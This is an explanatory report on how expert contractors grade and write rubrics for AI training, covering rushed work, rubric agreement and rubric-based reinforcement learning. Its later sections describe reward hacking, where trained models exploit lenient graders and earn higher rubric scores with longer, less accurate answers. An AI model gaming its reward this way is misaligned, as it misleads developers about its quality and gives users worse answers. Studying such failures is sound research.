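Forty-six percent of respondents said they received tasks for which they lacked adequate training several times a week or more. Another 37% chose "sometimes", defined as at least once a month. A headline figure, that 87% regularly receive such tasks, overstates the problem because it seems to include everyone who did not answer "never".

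The researchers piloted the survey with union members, then advertised it on social media and through worker networks. People with complaints were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages can't be applied to data workers in general. The interviews are more useful for understanding how a short deadline affects the work.

### How hurried work goes wrong

One former contractor for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described having a target of five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading 1,200 words would take the whole five minutes. A grader who skims will notice an answer's tone and structure but may miss one wrong sentence near the end, and other graders with the same target will tend to miss it too.

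Unpaid training also gives contractors a reason to skim the instructions. In the union survey, 56% of independent contractors received no pay for training, and AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found that Outlier's contractors mostly went unpaid for training and meetings. Instructions also change. A fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of bad work. Revisions are a problem for model training because two contractors who followed different versions will appear to disagree about the answer.

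Skipping a task is more honest than skimming it, but it changes who grades the hard cases. If the most careful contractors skip a long technical answer because they don't have time to grade it properly, the answer goes to someone who is less careful or doesn't realise how hard it is to grade.

Some contractors grade material outside their field. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised content if they lacked the expertise, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater without medical training would then judge the warfarin answer on its clarity and tone, which is the problem that led developers to hire professionals.

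Companies that hire professionals do not always have them grade work in their own field. A contractor with a PhD said that their company had recruited specialists in particular areas of biology but, except for one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. A business specialist at Outlier reported that a reviewer with no background in the subject had marked down one of their answers. The specialist also said that managers often discouraged appeals and advised contractors to raise their average by completing more tasks. Experts who follow that advice will learn to write what reviewers accept.

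Reviewers may also have reason to hurry, since rejecting a task can mean writing feedback and dealing with an appeal. Suppose 18 tasks in 100 contain an error, and a reviewer who reads everything finds two-thirds of the errors, leaving six. If she falls behind and approves half of the tasks unread, 12 errors remain, although the company's records show that she reviewed all 100 tasks.

Unclear standards also tempt contractors to give safe scores. Only 14% of the survey's respondents said the measures of their performance were completely clear, and 31% said a company had suspended them at some point. Extreme scores are the most likely to attract attention, so a nervous contractor might stay near the middle of the scale.

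A company that checks contractors by comparing their scores would reward this. If scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and a single rater's ICC is $r$, the average squared difference between the scores of two honest raters is

$$2\sigma^2(1-r)$$

If a contractor gives every answer the average score without reading it, the mean squared difference between her scores and an honest colleague's is $\sigma^2$. When the correlation $r$ between honest raters is below 0.5, her scores are closer to theirs than theirs are to one another's. At $r = 0.2$, roughly the figure for psychiatrists' ratings of correctness, the mean squared difference between honest raters is $1.6\sigma^2$. A company can catch her by also checking how much each contractor's scores vary, but nobody knows how common this practice is.

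### Contractors who use AI or rate at random

When the retail expert's target reached three and a half hours, she switched off Insightful, the monitoring software, and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to phrase a prompt so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the prompt sounded machine-written and, if so, make it sound more human.

Her prompts may still have been difficult, but a chatbot's suggestions are unlikely to include the kinds of failure that developers pay experts to find. Dzieza notes that models fail in unexpected ways. A model that can solve advanced physics problems may give directions that include a change between train lines that do not connect.

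For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article on the technology news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. Two of them said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One of the three called using AI "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

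Cox also obtained instructions for the people who review contractors' work. Reviewers must not use AI, even to correct grammar, and must not run detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable. They should judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue, and should not tell contractors what made them suspicious. Typical clues of AI use are repetitive wording, heavy use of em dashes and very fast work.

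It is sensible to look for a pattern across a contractor's texts. Suppose one contractor in ten uses AI, and a phrase appears in 30% of AI-written texts but only 10% of human ones. Seeing the phrase in one text raises the probability that the contractor used AI from 10% to 25%. If the phrase appears in six of the contractor's 20 texts, the probability is 71%.

This calculation treats the texts as independent, but they aren't if the contractor just likes the phrase. Someone who has always used em dashes will use them in every task and look guiltier each time. Reviewers keep their reasons secret, so an innocent contractor can't easily explain. Speed is also hard to interpret, because contractors risk dismissal for being too slow as well.

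According to Cox, Mercor says that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them. The dismissals support at least the claim about removals, but they don't show what share of AI use the company detects. Reviewers who look for telltale wording will find it much more easily in written work than in a choice between two answers.

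A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox about paying no attention and either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

The contractor is mostly right about preference comparisons. If one rater in 300 always gives the opposite of an honest judgment, the training signal falls by 0.7%, and the developer needs about 1.3% more labels to compensate. If one rater in ten did this, the developer would need 56% more labels, or 23% more if those raters chose at random instead.

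A rubric has less protection, because often only one person writes it. If a physician gives a dangerous recommendation a positive weight, deliberately or carelessly, and the reviewer misses it, every answer to that prompt that includes the recommendation will earn a higher reward.

### Lawsuits over who controls the work

By March 2026, workers had brought three class actions against Mercor within six months, according to Dzieza. The law firm Clarkson was suing Mercor and several other data companies. Surge AI and Scale AI had faced earlier suits, and Scale AI was settling. The claims against Mercor were still allegations, and a settlement by Scale AI would not prove the claims against it.

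All these suits accuse the companies of treating workers as independent contractors while exerting "extraordinary control" over them. In a complaint filed in December 2025, one worker alleges that he learned only after accepting a project that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts. He could have lost access to the platform if he abandoned the project. Mercor lowered its rate for tagging videos to $16, which was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote on Slack that people in those states who were already on the project could continue if they wished.

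The suits are about employment rights, but the outcome could affect data quality. An American employer generally has to pay employees for work it knows about, so if contractors became employees, unpaid overruns would be a legal risk. The current arrangement may also discourage good supervision, because contractors look more like employees the more closely a company trains and directs them. One rater in the union survey said that employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it so that they do not have to pay for it.

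### How much weight the testimony can bear

Dzieza spoke to about 30 people, while Mercor alone has around 30,000 contractors working each week. People with a grievance are more likely to talk to a journalist, but this bias would have to be very large for such complaints to be rare among contractors. Suppose "nearly every" means that 90% of the interviewees reported worsening conditions. If contractors with that experience were ten times as likely as others to give an interview, 47% of all contractors would have had it. If they were 50 times as likely, the share would be 15%.

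Some accounts are also believable because they are unflattering to the contractors who gave them. The retail expert and the contractor who picked the worst answers both admitted to breaking the rules, although anonymity made this less risky. Mercor told Dzieza that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. This addresses the complaint about insecurity, but not the one about shrinking time targets.

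The testimony is weaker evidence about physicians than about other professionals. The people Dzieza quotes are mostly writers, designers and others in creative fields, many of whom had lost their usual work and badly needed the money. A physician with a clinic to go back to can refuse an unrealistic deadline, but if she leaves, the vendor may replace her with someone who can't afford to refuse.

This evidence doesn't show how much the deadlines reduce accuracy, because nobody has published contractors' error rates under different time targets. Data companies could measure this using work they already hold. When they shorten the time target for preference comparisons, they could have experts check a sample from before and after the change, without telling them which target applied. If the true error rate rose from 18% to 25% and the experts were right 82% of the time, checking about 1,700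 comparisons from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At ten minutes per comparison and Mercor's January average of $86 an hour, this would cost around $49,000, or about 1% of what Mercor pays its contractors in a day.

### Whether high pay and vetting protect quality

The companies' case for their contractors' reliability starts with hiring. Mercor screens applicants with AI video interviews, and Katya found that hers was based on a proper reading of her résumé. She also had to pass a background check, and she got only three of the dozens of jobs she applied for. Other workers check the finished tasks. Data companies say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating, and their employees told Dzieza that keeping out AI-written work is a constant struggle.

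High pay should help too. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, has said that nothing in this market matters more than having excellent people and treating them very well. The company pays poets $150 an hour, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. Contractors told Advisor Perspectives that the pay was excellent, and Dzieza met a playwright who was earning $10,000 a month. People who joined Mercor during its early expansion said they were treated well and had human supervisors to answer their questions.

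High pay attracts people who know the subject, and Katya's first project, with several hours for each task, probably allowed careful work. But vetting an expert's knowledge when she joins can't show how carefully she will read her tenth answer of the evening with a deadline approaching.

High pay encourages care only if the contractor expects the work to continue. In the earlier example of a physician who earned $15 per comparison, skimming stopped being worthwhile only when each mistake the company found cost her $625. If she earns $40 an hour more than she could elsewhere and works ten hours a week, losing the work costs her $10,400 when the project has six months left, but only $400 when it has one week left. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes even the best-paid trainers, who earn $150 an hour or more, as expendable.

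The threat of dismissal also has to depend on how well people work if it is to make them more careful. Contractors on Surge AI's platform, Data Annotation Tech, often learn that they have lost their jobs when they log in and find no tasks and no explanation. After losing his job this way, one man who taught voice models to respond with suitable emotion wondered whether he had worked too much or his work had got worse. A contractor who can't tell which mistakes would get her dismissed has little reason to spend extra time avoiding them.

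## How the wording of a rubric changes what experts agree on

A data company that wants its contractors to agree more often can give them more time, hire them more selectively, or ask them a narrower question. For example, two physicians who disagree about whether an answer on warfarin is good will probably agree about whether it names two signs of bleeding.

### From near-perfect agreement to almost none

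For *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, professionals in 83 occupations wrote 200 tasks and about 71 marking criteria for each. Each task requires an AI model to read files such as floor plans, X-rays and charts, and usually to turn them into a finished report, spreadsheet or slide deck. On 50 of the tasks, three experts independently marked a model's work, and any two of them agreed on 99.8% of the criteria. They marked about a third of the criteria as failed, so they can't have agreed just by passing everything. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.996.

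Singh and colleagues say such agreement was to be expected, because the criteria are factual checks that state the value, tolerance or label to look for. For this comparison they also left out criteria with the two lowest weights, which make up almost half of the total, and removed some redundant ones that the work had passed. But narrow wording probably doesn't fully explain the agreement. If the experts' errors were independent, each expert marked only about one criterion in 1,000 wrongly. The online workers who checked emissions figures answered an equally narrow question but missed 18% of the wrong digits.

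The 99.8% agreement shows that the experts found the same things in the files. Whether the stated values are correct depends on the professional who solved the task and the colleague who reviewed it.

Agreement was far lower in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a study of a chatbot for pregnant women in India. Three medical professionals scored 59 of its answers, though not every expert scored every answer. On a three-point scale, their weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.45 for medical correctness and 0.14 for communication.

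Jha and colleagues attribute the second figure to the subjectivity of tone and clarity, but the criteria also differed in form. The experts judged correctness claim by claim, but gave communication a single score covering readability, jargon, flow and conciseness. Two experts who agreed about how long an answer was and how much jargon it used could still score it differently if one disliked jargon and the other disliked long answers.

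The kappas also make the difference look larger than it is. An expert's score was within half a point of the colleagues' average 78% of the time for correctness and 72% of the time for communication. Most of the answers were good, so there were few real differences in quality for the experts to agree on. In *CARE-MI* (2023), three experts who rated Chinese answers about maternity and infant care also agreed more on correctness (kappa 0.76) than on how easy the answers were to interpret (0.57).

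Adding more criteria to a rubric doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors marked students' research proposals on 36 criteria and the students' peer reviews on 24. The instructors' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged only 0.20 and was lowest on the content of the proposals, such as their motivation and methodology.

### When experts write their own rubrics

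Narrow criteria shift the difficult decisions from the people who mark answers to the person who writes the rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters who writes the rubric. Three people who had graded business school cases each wrote a rubric for the same question, using the same reference solution, and then used their own rubric to mark the same AI answer.

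The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and any two differed by an average of 3.6 criteria. Only 14 of the 30 pairs of scores (46.7%) were within ten percentage points of each other. On one question, the three graders' scores for a single answer ranged from 0% to 100%. The evidence is thin because the graders shared only ten questions.

Patel and colleagues compared the number of criteria but not their content, so two rubrics with ten criteria each could have had little in common. Their figures also can't be used to separate differences in writing rubrics from differences in marking with them. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) separates the two, but for a language model, which wrote three rubrics independently for each programming task. Scores for the same piece of code had a standard deviation of 0.081 between rubrics and 0.020 when a grader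 marked it repeatedly with one rubric. If experts behave similarly, studies in which everyone marks with the same rubric leave out most of the variation.

The largest comparison of rubrics written by different experts comes from Canvas Medical, which makes software that turns consultations into clinical notes. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians independently write a rubric for each of 823 cases. A model grader then ranked ten AI-written notes per case, once with each rubric. In the later experiments, the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.38 to 0.43. If ties are ignored, a tau of 0.40 means the two rubrics put 70% of pairs of notes in the same order, about the rate at which GDPval's graders agreed.

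This probably overestimates how alike the clinicians' ideas were, because every rubric had to include a line on completeness and one on repetition, and clinicians could start from a ready-made draft. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that when language models each wrote their own rubric, the agreement between their scores was only 0.22 to 0.25. Giving them the same headings, with no content underneath, more than doubled it. A data company that gives every contractor a template should expect a similar increase in agreement, but that would not mean the contractors know more.

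Experts also readily approve of rubrics they would not have written. The graders in Patel and colleagues' study judged every machine-written rubric they reviewed to be acceptable or mainly acceptable, even though their own rubrics often led to quite different scores.

### Rubrics by experts and by models

Shah and colleagues found that, in their later experiments, a language model's rubrics agreed with clinicians' rubrics about as well as the clinicians' agreed with one another (a tau of 0.42 to 0.46). In the earlier experiments, when the notes were worse, clinicians agreed more with each other than with the model. By the end, the median note scored about 95%, so there was little difference between notes to rank.

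In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges 1,147 pairs of answers. The judges picked the better answer 27 percentage points more often with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. Models were good at turning explicit instructions into criteria but missed unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that model-written rubrics tend to emphasise format and length and neglect safety. It also cites an experiment in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered a judge's accuracy from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%.

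The two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers. A senior reviewer also made each of their human rubrics by merging two people's versions, keeping only criteria that reflected a consensus.

When two experts each write a rubric for the same task, keeping only the requirements they both included makes the final rubric less subjective but more likely to omit something. Suppose each expert independently remembers an important requirement 80% of the time. A rubric that keeps only what both wrote will include that requirement 64% of the time, compared with 96% for one that combines their lists.

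### Six lines that everyone marks the same way

Return to the warfarin patient and her new antibiotic. Suppose two answers reach the graders.

The first answer tells her not to start the antibiotic until she has spoken to the prescriber or a pharmacist, because the antibiotic interacts with warfarin and can cause serious bleeding. It lists black stools and unusual bruising as warning signs.

The second answer explains that the antibiotic interacts with warfarin by blocking a liver enzyme, CYP2C9. It mentions the INR, a blood test of clotting, and gives the same warning signs. It then says she can safely start tonight if she takes the two pills several hours apart.

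| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the antibiotic interacts with warfarin | 3 | Met | Met |
| Names the liver enzyme involved | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Mentions the INR | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Addresses whether taking the pills at different times helps | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Names at least two signs of bleeding | 2 | Met | Met |
| Tells the patient to contact the prescriber or a pharmacist | 4 | Met | Not met |
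| **Total** | **19** | **9** | **15** |

Any number of physicians could mark these lines with 100% agreement and a kappa of 1, but the dangerous answer would still score six points higher.

### Faults in rubrics and how to find them

An answer can satisfy the line about timing by raising the subject, whatever it says about it. Such criteria are common. A sample rubric from Patel and colleagues includes "Answer notes regulatory or CE-mark compliance risk" and a line that an answer can satisfy if it "computes or discusses" break-even economics. A developer can detect this fault by reversing the relevant claim in an answer and having someone mark it again. If the mark stays the same, the criterion tests only whether the answer mentions the subject. Scores that rise with length are another sign, since longer answers mention more things.

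The rubric also has no penalty for telling the patient that the combination is safe. Deleting the dangerous sentence would lower the second answer's score from 15 to 13. Shah and colleagues' rubrics have the same limitation, because every criterion begins with "Reward for" and every weight is positive. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring does not check for false statements outside the checklist. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example in which a factual error goes unnoticed because no criterion covers it.

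Omissions like these can't be seen in the marks alone, but they show up when experts also give an overall opinion. Experts will reject some answers that scored highly, or write comments that fit none of the criteria, as happened with Jha and colleagues' first, four-part rubric. Tied scores can also point to an omission. In an example from *RubricCraft* (2026), two spreadsheets contain the same correct totals, but one uses formulas that update and the other uses pasted numbers. They get the same score because no criterion covers that difference.

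*WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, deducts five points for failing one of its safety criteria and one point for poor formatting. The finance and law experts who wrote rubrics for Akyürek and colleagues could weight each criterion from −10 to 10.

Putting two demands in one criterion causes disagreement even when experts see the answer the same way. One example is the criterion "explains the risk of bleeding and names two signs". If 30% of answers do only one of these, and half of the physicians accept that as enough, two physicians will disagree on 15% of all answers on average. They will disagree only on the half-complete answers, and the disagreement will disappear when they mark each demand separately.

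But criteria can be split too finely. Jha and colleagues replaced their four broad criteria with 13 narrower ones, which overlapped so much that they were hard to score consistently. The team then settled on eight, including two that sort answers into categories, such as refusing correctly or failing to refuse when necessary.

Evaluative words such as "clear" or "adequate" leave each expert to decide how clear or adequate a response must be to pass. Such wording had only a small effect on disagreement in HealthBench, so it may matter less than guides to rubric writing suggest. Where it does matter, physicians' pass rates will differ persistently on the criterion that uses it and match on others. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, a 2026 paper, suggests also checking whether a rubric's criteria fit the task better than generic statements about quality do.

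Deleting every rubric line on which experts disagree can remove what matters most. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three readers scored essays by Korean students and by language models on 16 criteria. The readers agreed weakly on creativity and natural phrasing, where the students did at least as well as every model. Deleting those criteria would have made the scores more consistent but hidden the students' strengths.

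Weights are often little more than guesses. Patel and colleagues give every criterion the same weight, but in the warfarin example the dangerous answer would still score higher, because it meets five criteria and the safe one meets three. The safe answer would score higher only if the criterion about contacting a professional had a weight of more than 10, instead of 4. If small changes in the weights reverse many rankings, the rankings depend more on those guesses than on the experts' marks.

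A criterion's weight also does not determine its influence on its own. If criteria are independent, a line with weight $w$ and pass rate $p$ adds

$$w^2p(1-p)$$

to the variance of the scores. A five-point line that 98% of answers pass adds 0.49, while a two-point line that half of them pass adds 1. The second has about twice the influence, although the writer considered it less than half as important. A developer can find such mismatches by comparing each line's weight with its share of the variance.

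Finally, writers may include a line, or give it a high weight, because the current model fails it. For example, a line that requires the enzyme's name separates answers well, but the name is of no use to the patient. A line can also be hard to pass because it is wrong, just as questions that models fail are more likely to have false reference answers. One way to check a line is to have other physicians answer the question. If their good answers also fail the line, it probably doesn't measure quality.

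Errors by the model grader can add to the problem. Singh and colleagues base their headline score on 7,888 hard criteria, defined as those that at least one of four older models failed in at least two of three runs. Their grader wrongly fails 2.1% of criteria that experts pass. If these errors are random, only about 0.5% of the criteria that all four models meet would be misclassified as hard. But if the grader makes the same error in every run, for example by requiring exact wording, the figure could be as high as 8%.

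*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Handshake AI, automates several of these checks. A language model writes deliberately bad answers, a second reviews them without seeing the rubric, and any fault that the rubric missed becomes a new criterion. The method also calculates, for each line,

$$e=\text{pass rate of a stronger model}-\text{pass rate of a weaker model}$$

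and deletes the line if $e$ is below −0.10.

This is a sensible warning sign, but it is a crude rule for deletion because the method uses only five answers from the stronger model and three from the weaker one. A sound criterion that both models meet 80% of the time would fall below the threshold by chance in about 37% of cases. The rule would also keep the line about the liver enzyme if stronger models name the enzyme more often.

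### Correcting a line instead of a score

Defenders of narrow criteria can reply that at least these faults are visible. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) contrasts analytic marking, which takes each criterion separately, with holistic rating, in which the marker considers everything at once. If a physician gives the second warfarin answer a holistic rating of 8 out of 10, nobody can tell from the number whether she missed the sentence about spacing out the pills or believed it.

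When readers score each criterion separately, someone who cares more about ideas than spelling can recalculate the scores without asking the readers to mark anything again. In Park and Han's study, the models' essays beat the students' by 18.35 points out of 100, and 8.19 of those points came from two criteria, spelling and an appropriate register. All 72 ratings of the models' essays had full marks for spelling.

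The warfarin rubric can also be fixed one line at a time. Changing the timing criterion to "States that taking the pills at different times does not make the combination safe" lowers the second answer's score from 15 to 13. Cutting the points for naming the enzyme from 5 to 1 lowers it to 9, the same as the first answer's. Adding a 10-point penalty for saying that she can start without consulting anyone lowers it to −1. A model grader could then apply the new rubric to every stored answer, while correcting holistic scores would mean paying physicians to read the answers again.

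But noticing that something is wrong usually requires a holistic judgment. Shah and colleagues asked each clinician to pick the best and worst of several notes, then accepted a rubric only if the best note consistently scored higher. Of the 5,797 rubrics clinicians created, 3,060 passed. The rest may include early drafts and cases where the notes were nearly equal, but so many failures suggest that experts often struggle to turn their own preferences into criteria.

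Developers can therefore use comparisons to check their rubrics. A physician who hasn't seen the rubric chooses the better answer in each pair, and the rubric's writer reviews every pair where that choice doesn't match the scores. One comparison of the two warfarin answers would probably reveal the problem, which would stay hidden even if a hundred more physicians marked the same six lines.

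## What happens when models are trained on expert rubrics

Comparing two answers exposes a fault in a rubric only if one of them exploits it. Training is a harsher test, because a model that writes thousands of answers and learns to write more like the ones that score well will probably end up exploiting the fault. In 2026, several companies published experiments in which they trained models on rubrics and then used a different measure to check whether the answers had improved.

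### How a rubric trains a model

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that compares a model's answers to the same prompt with one another. One step works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt, usually 8 or 16.
2. A model grader marks every criterion as met or not met for each answer.
3. The weights of the criteria that an answer meets add up to its reward, $r_i$.
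4. The algorithm works out how far each reward lies above or below the group's average, $\bar r$, measured in the group's standard deviation, $s$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

5. It then adjusts the model so that answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers for the warfarin patient, and the grader uses the original three-line rubric, with weights of 5, 4 and 2. The first answer meets all three criteria and scores 11. The second explains the interaction and lists signs of bleeding, but only says that she may want to check with a doctor, so it scores 7. The other two only explain the interaction and score 5 each. Subtracting the average of 7 from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives values of 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes the first answer more likely and leaves the second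 about as likely as before.

If the grader instead counts "may want to check with a doctor" as telling her to contact one, the rewards become 11, 11, 5 and 5, and the values become 1, 1, −1 and −1. That one lenient mark makes training favour the vague answer as strongly as the clear one.

The model learns only from differences in reward among its answers to the same prompt, so it learns nothing when all the answers get the same reward. This happens often when the reward is simply pass or fail. For example, a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all eight attempts at a prompt 43% of the time. Rubrics help because they can rank those eight failures by how close each came to succeeding.

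### Gains from small sets of expert rubrics

The best evidence that expert rubrics work comes from Surge AI, a company that sells them. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 900 tasks, mostly in business writing, scheduling and data handling. An expert wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each task, and a second expert reviewed them.

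The experts also tested every criterion on a model grader. The criterion's author marked a sample answer by hand and checked that the grader agreed, then edited the answer so that the correct mark changed and checked that the grader's mark changed too. A criterion requiring a poem to avoid alliteration failed this test because the grader counted "his heart" as alliteration.

Training on expert rubrics raised the share of criteria the model met on new tasks from 57.9% to 73.4%. A model about 60 times as large met 73.9% without this training. The trained model still missed about five of the 19 criteria on a typical task, so most of its answers would need correcting.

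Results on tests by other organisations are more convincing, because a model can't do well on them just by learning Surge AI's style of rubric. The model's score rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF, Meta's test of following instructions, and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, which uses longer conversations. In a second experiment, Surge AI trained a much larger model, GLM 4.6, to do customer support in a simulated business. Training raised the share of new tasks it completed from 25.4% to 36.8%, and also improved its results on three outside tests.

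These results show that a model can learn something general from a small number of expert rubrics, but not that the rubrics had to come from experts, because nobody trained the same model on the same tasks with rubrics by laypeople or language models. Mehta and colleagues point out that their gain on AdvancedIF was larger than the 6.7 points another team achieved with machine-written rubrics, but they call the comparison "suggestive rather than controlled"; the two teams used different models and training methods. Mehta and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model only once, and looked for reward hacking only by reading a sample of its answers.

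Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used far less expert time in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They work for Vanguard, an investment company that would save money if a few hours of expert judgment could train a whole system. Their model rewrites a user's question so that a search engine finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team turned those explanations into four weighted criteria for a model grader.

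The team trained on this rubric only after checking that the grader's scores separated good rewrites from bad ones and ranked them as the experts had. This safeguard is sensible and easy for other developers to copy. But the team ran the check on the same examples the rubric came from, and doesn't report in the paper's main text how closely the two rankings agreed.

| Reward during training | Answer among the top three passages |
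|---|---|
| No training, original question | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail, depending on whether search finds the answer | 68.0% |
| Graded score for search results | 71.9% |
| Graded score plus the experts' rubric | 73.6% to 74.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 6% is measured from the second row to the last. The rubric itself added about two percentage points, the difference between the last two rows. Similarly, the share of prompts the model could learn from rose from 6.5% to about 44%, but the graded search score alone had already raised it to 41%.

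The two-point gain is probably not a fluke of the test set, which had 9,000 questions, and it was similar at three different weights for the rubric. But it may not reflect expertise, because a layperson could probably have written the same rubric. The criteria are that a rewrite keeps the question's meaning, names and dates, adds distinguishing terms and is cleanly written. The test questions were also general, not financial.

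An experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite is a more direct sign that a rubric's content matters. A model trained on rubrics written with a reference answer at hand scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for a model trained on rubrics written without one.

### When the grader passes what it should fail

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for the damage that training on rubrics can do. They work for Scale AI, which sells expert data, so they have little commercial reason to exaggerate the faults of rubrics, though customers worried about those faults may also pay for better rubrics.

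The researchers first measured how often possible graders disagreed with the majority verdict of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The table shows these errors as a share of all criteria.

| Model grader | Medicine, wrongly met | Medicine, wrongly not met | Science, wrongly met | Science, wrongly not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
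| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

When GPT-4o-mini grades an untrained model's answers in medicine, roughly a third of the passes it awards are wrong, despite its 83% agreement rate, because the untrained model meets only about 29% of the criteria.

The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, and did the same with 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection that language models generated. The three stronger models graded the answers with the same rubrics, but only to monitor progress.

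With GPT-4o-mini as the medical grader, the training reward kept rising. The score from the stronger models rose from 0.25 to 0.38 about halfway through training, then fell to 0.36. Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. All three stronger models rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. In science, the figure rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both fields, with no upward trend.

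Part of the rise would happen even if the model never exploited the grader, because a larger share of new passes will be lucky ones once real improvement slows. However, luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the model's HealthBench score also peaked and then fell when GPT-4o-mini was the grader, but not when GPT-OSS-120B was. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

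The graders made three kinds of errors in similar proportions. In 36% of the 53,447 cases, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader accepted something the answer only implied, or a claim without the explanation the criterion required. In 29%, the answer was on the right subject but its content differed from what the criterion required. Both graders made these errors in the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. Splitting criteria that combine requirements into separate ones, which also helps experts agree, should prevent many errors of the first kind.

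Testing a grader before training may not show how much harm it will do. The team compared the graders with about 3,200 marks that human experts in each field had given to answers by older GPT-4 models. GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 of about 80, level with the three stronger models, and GPT-4o-mini had 75 to 76. A developer might reasonably have accepted a difference of about five points to save money. The test gave no indication that GPT-4o-mini would be much less reliable than GPT-OSS-120B when used in training.

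Gupta and Joshi cite another experiment in which graders that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These cut-offs clearly don't apply everywhere, since GPT-4o-mini's agreement in science was only 76% and the model still improved somewhat according to the stronger models' marks.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

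Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the medical model learned to write answers that satisfied the rubric at the expense of other qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its answers to 500 prompts with those of the untrained model. When the three stronger models used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where it lost ground:

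| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to errors or unwanted content. An expert can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every way it could mislead. After training, the model's answers were nearly three times as long as before.

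The drop in factual correctness may reflect longer answers rather than less reliable claims. The rating scale counts false claims, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so a longer answer can score lower even if its claims are just as reliable. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the content criteria contained more false claims, but not a larger share of false ones. A patient who reads the whole answer still encounters more errors.

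*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger fall. The paper came out of an internship at ByteDance, which develops its own AI models. It also proposes a new training method, which looks better the worse the standard method does. The team trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts, with ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the grader. They then used another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to score answers to HealthBench questions in two ways. "Coverage" is the score on the criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. "Appropriateness" is the score on general criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear.

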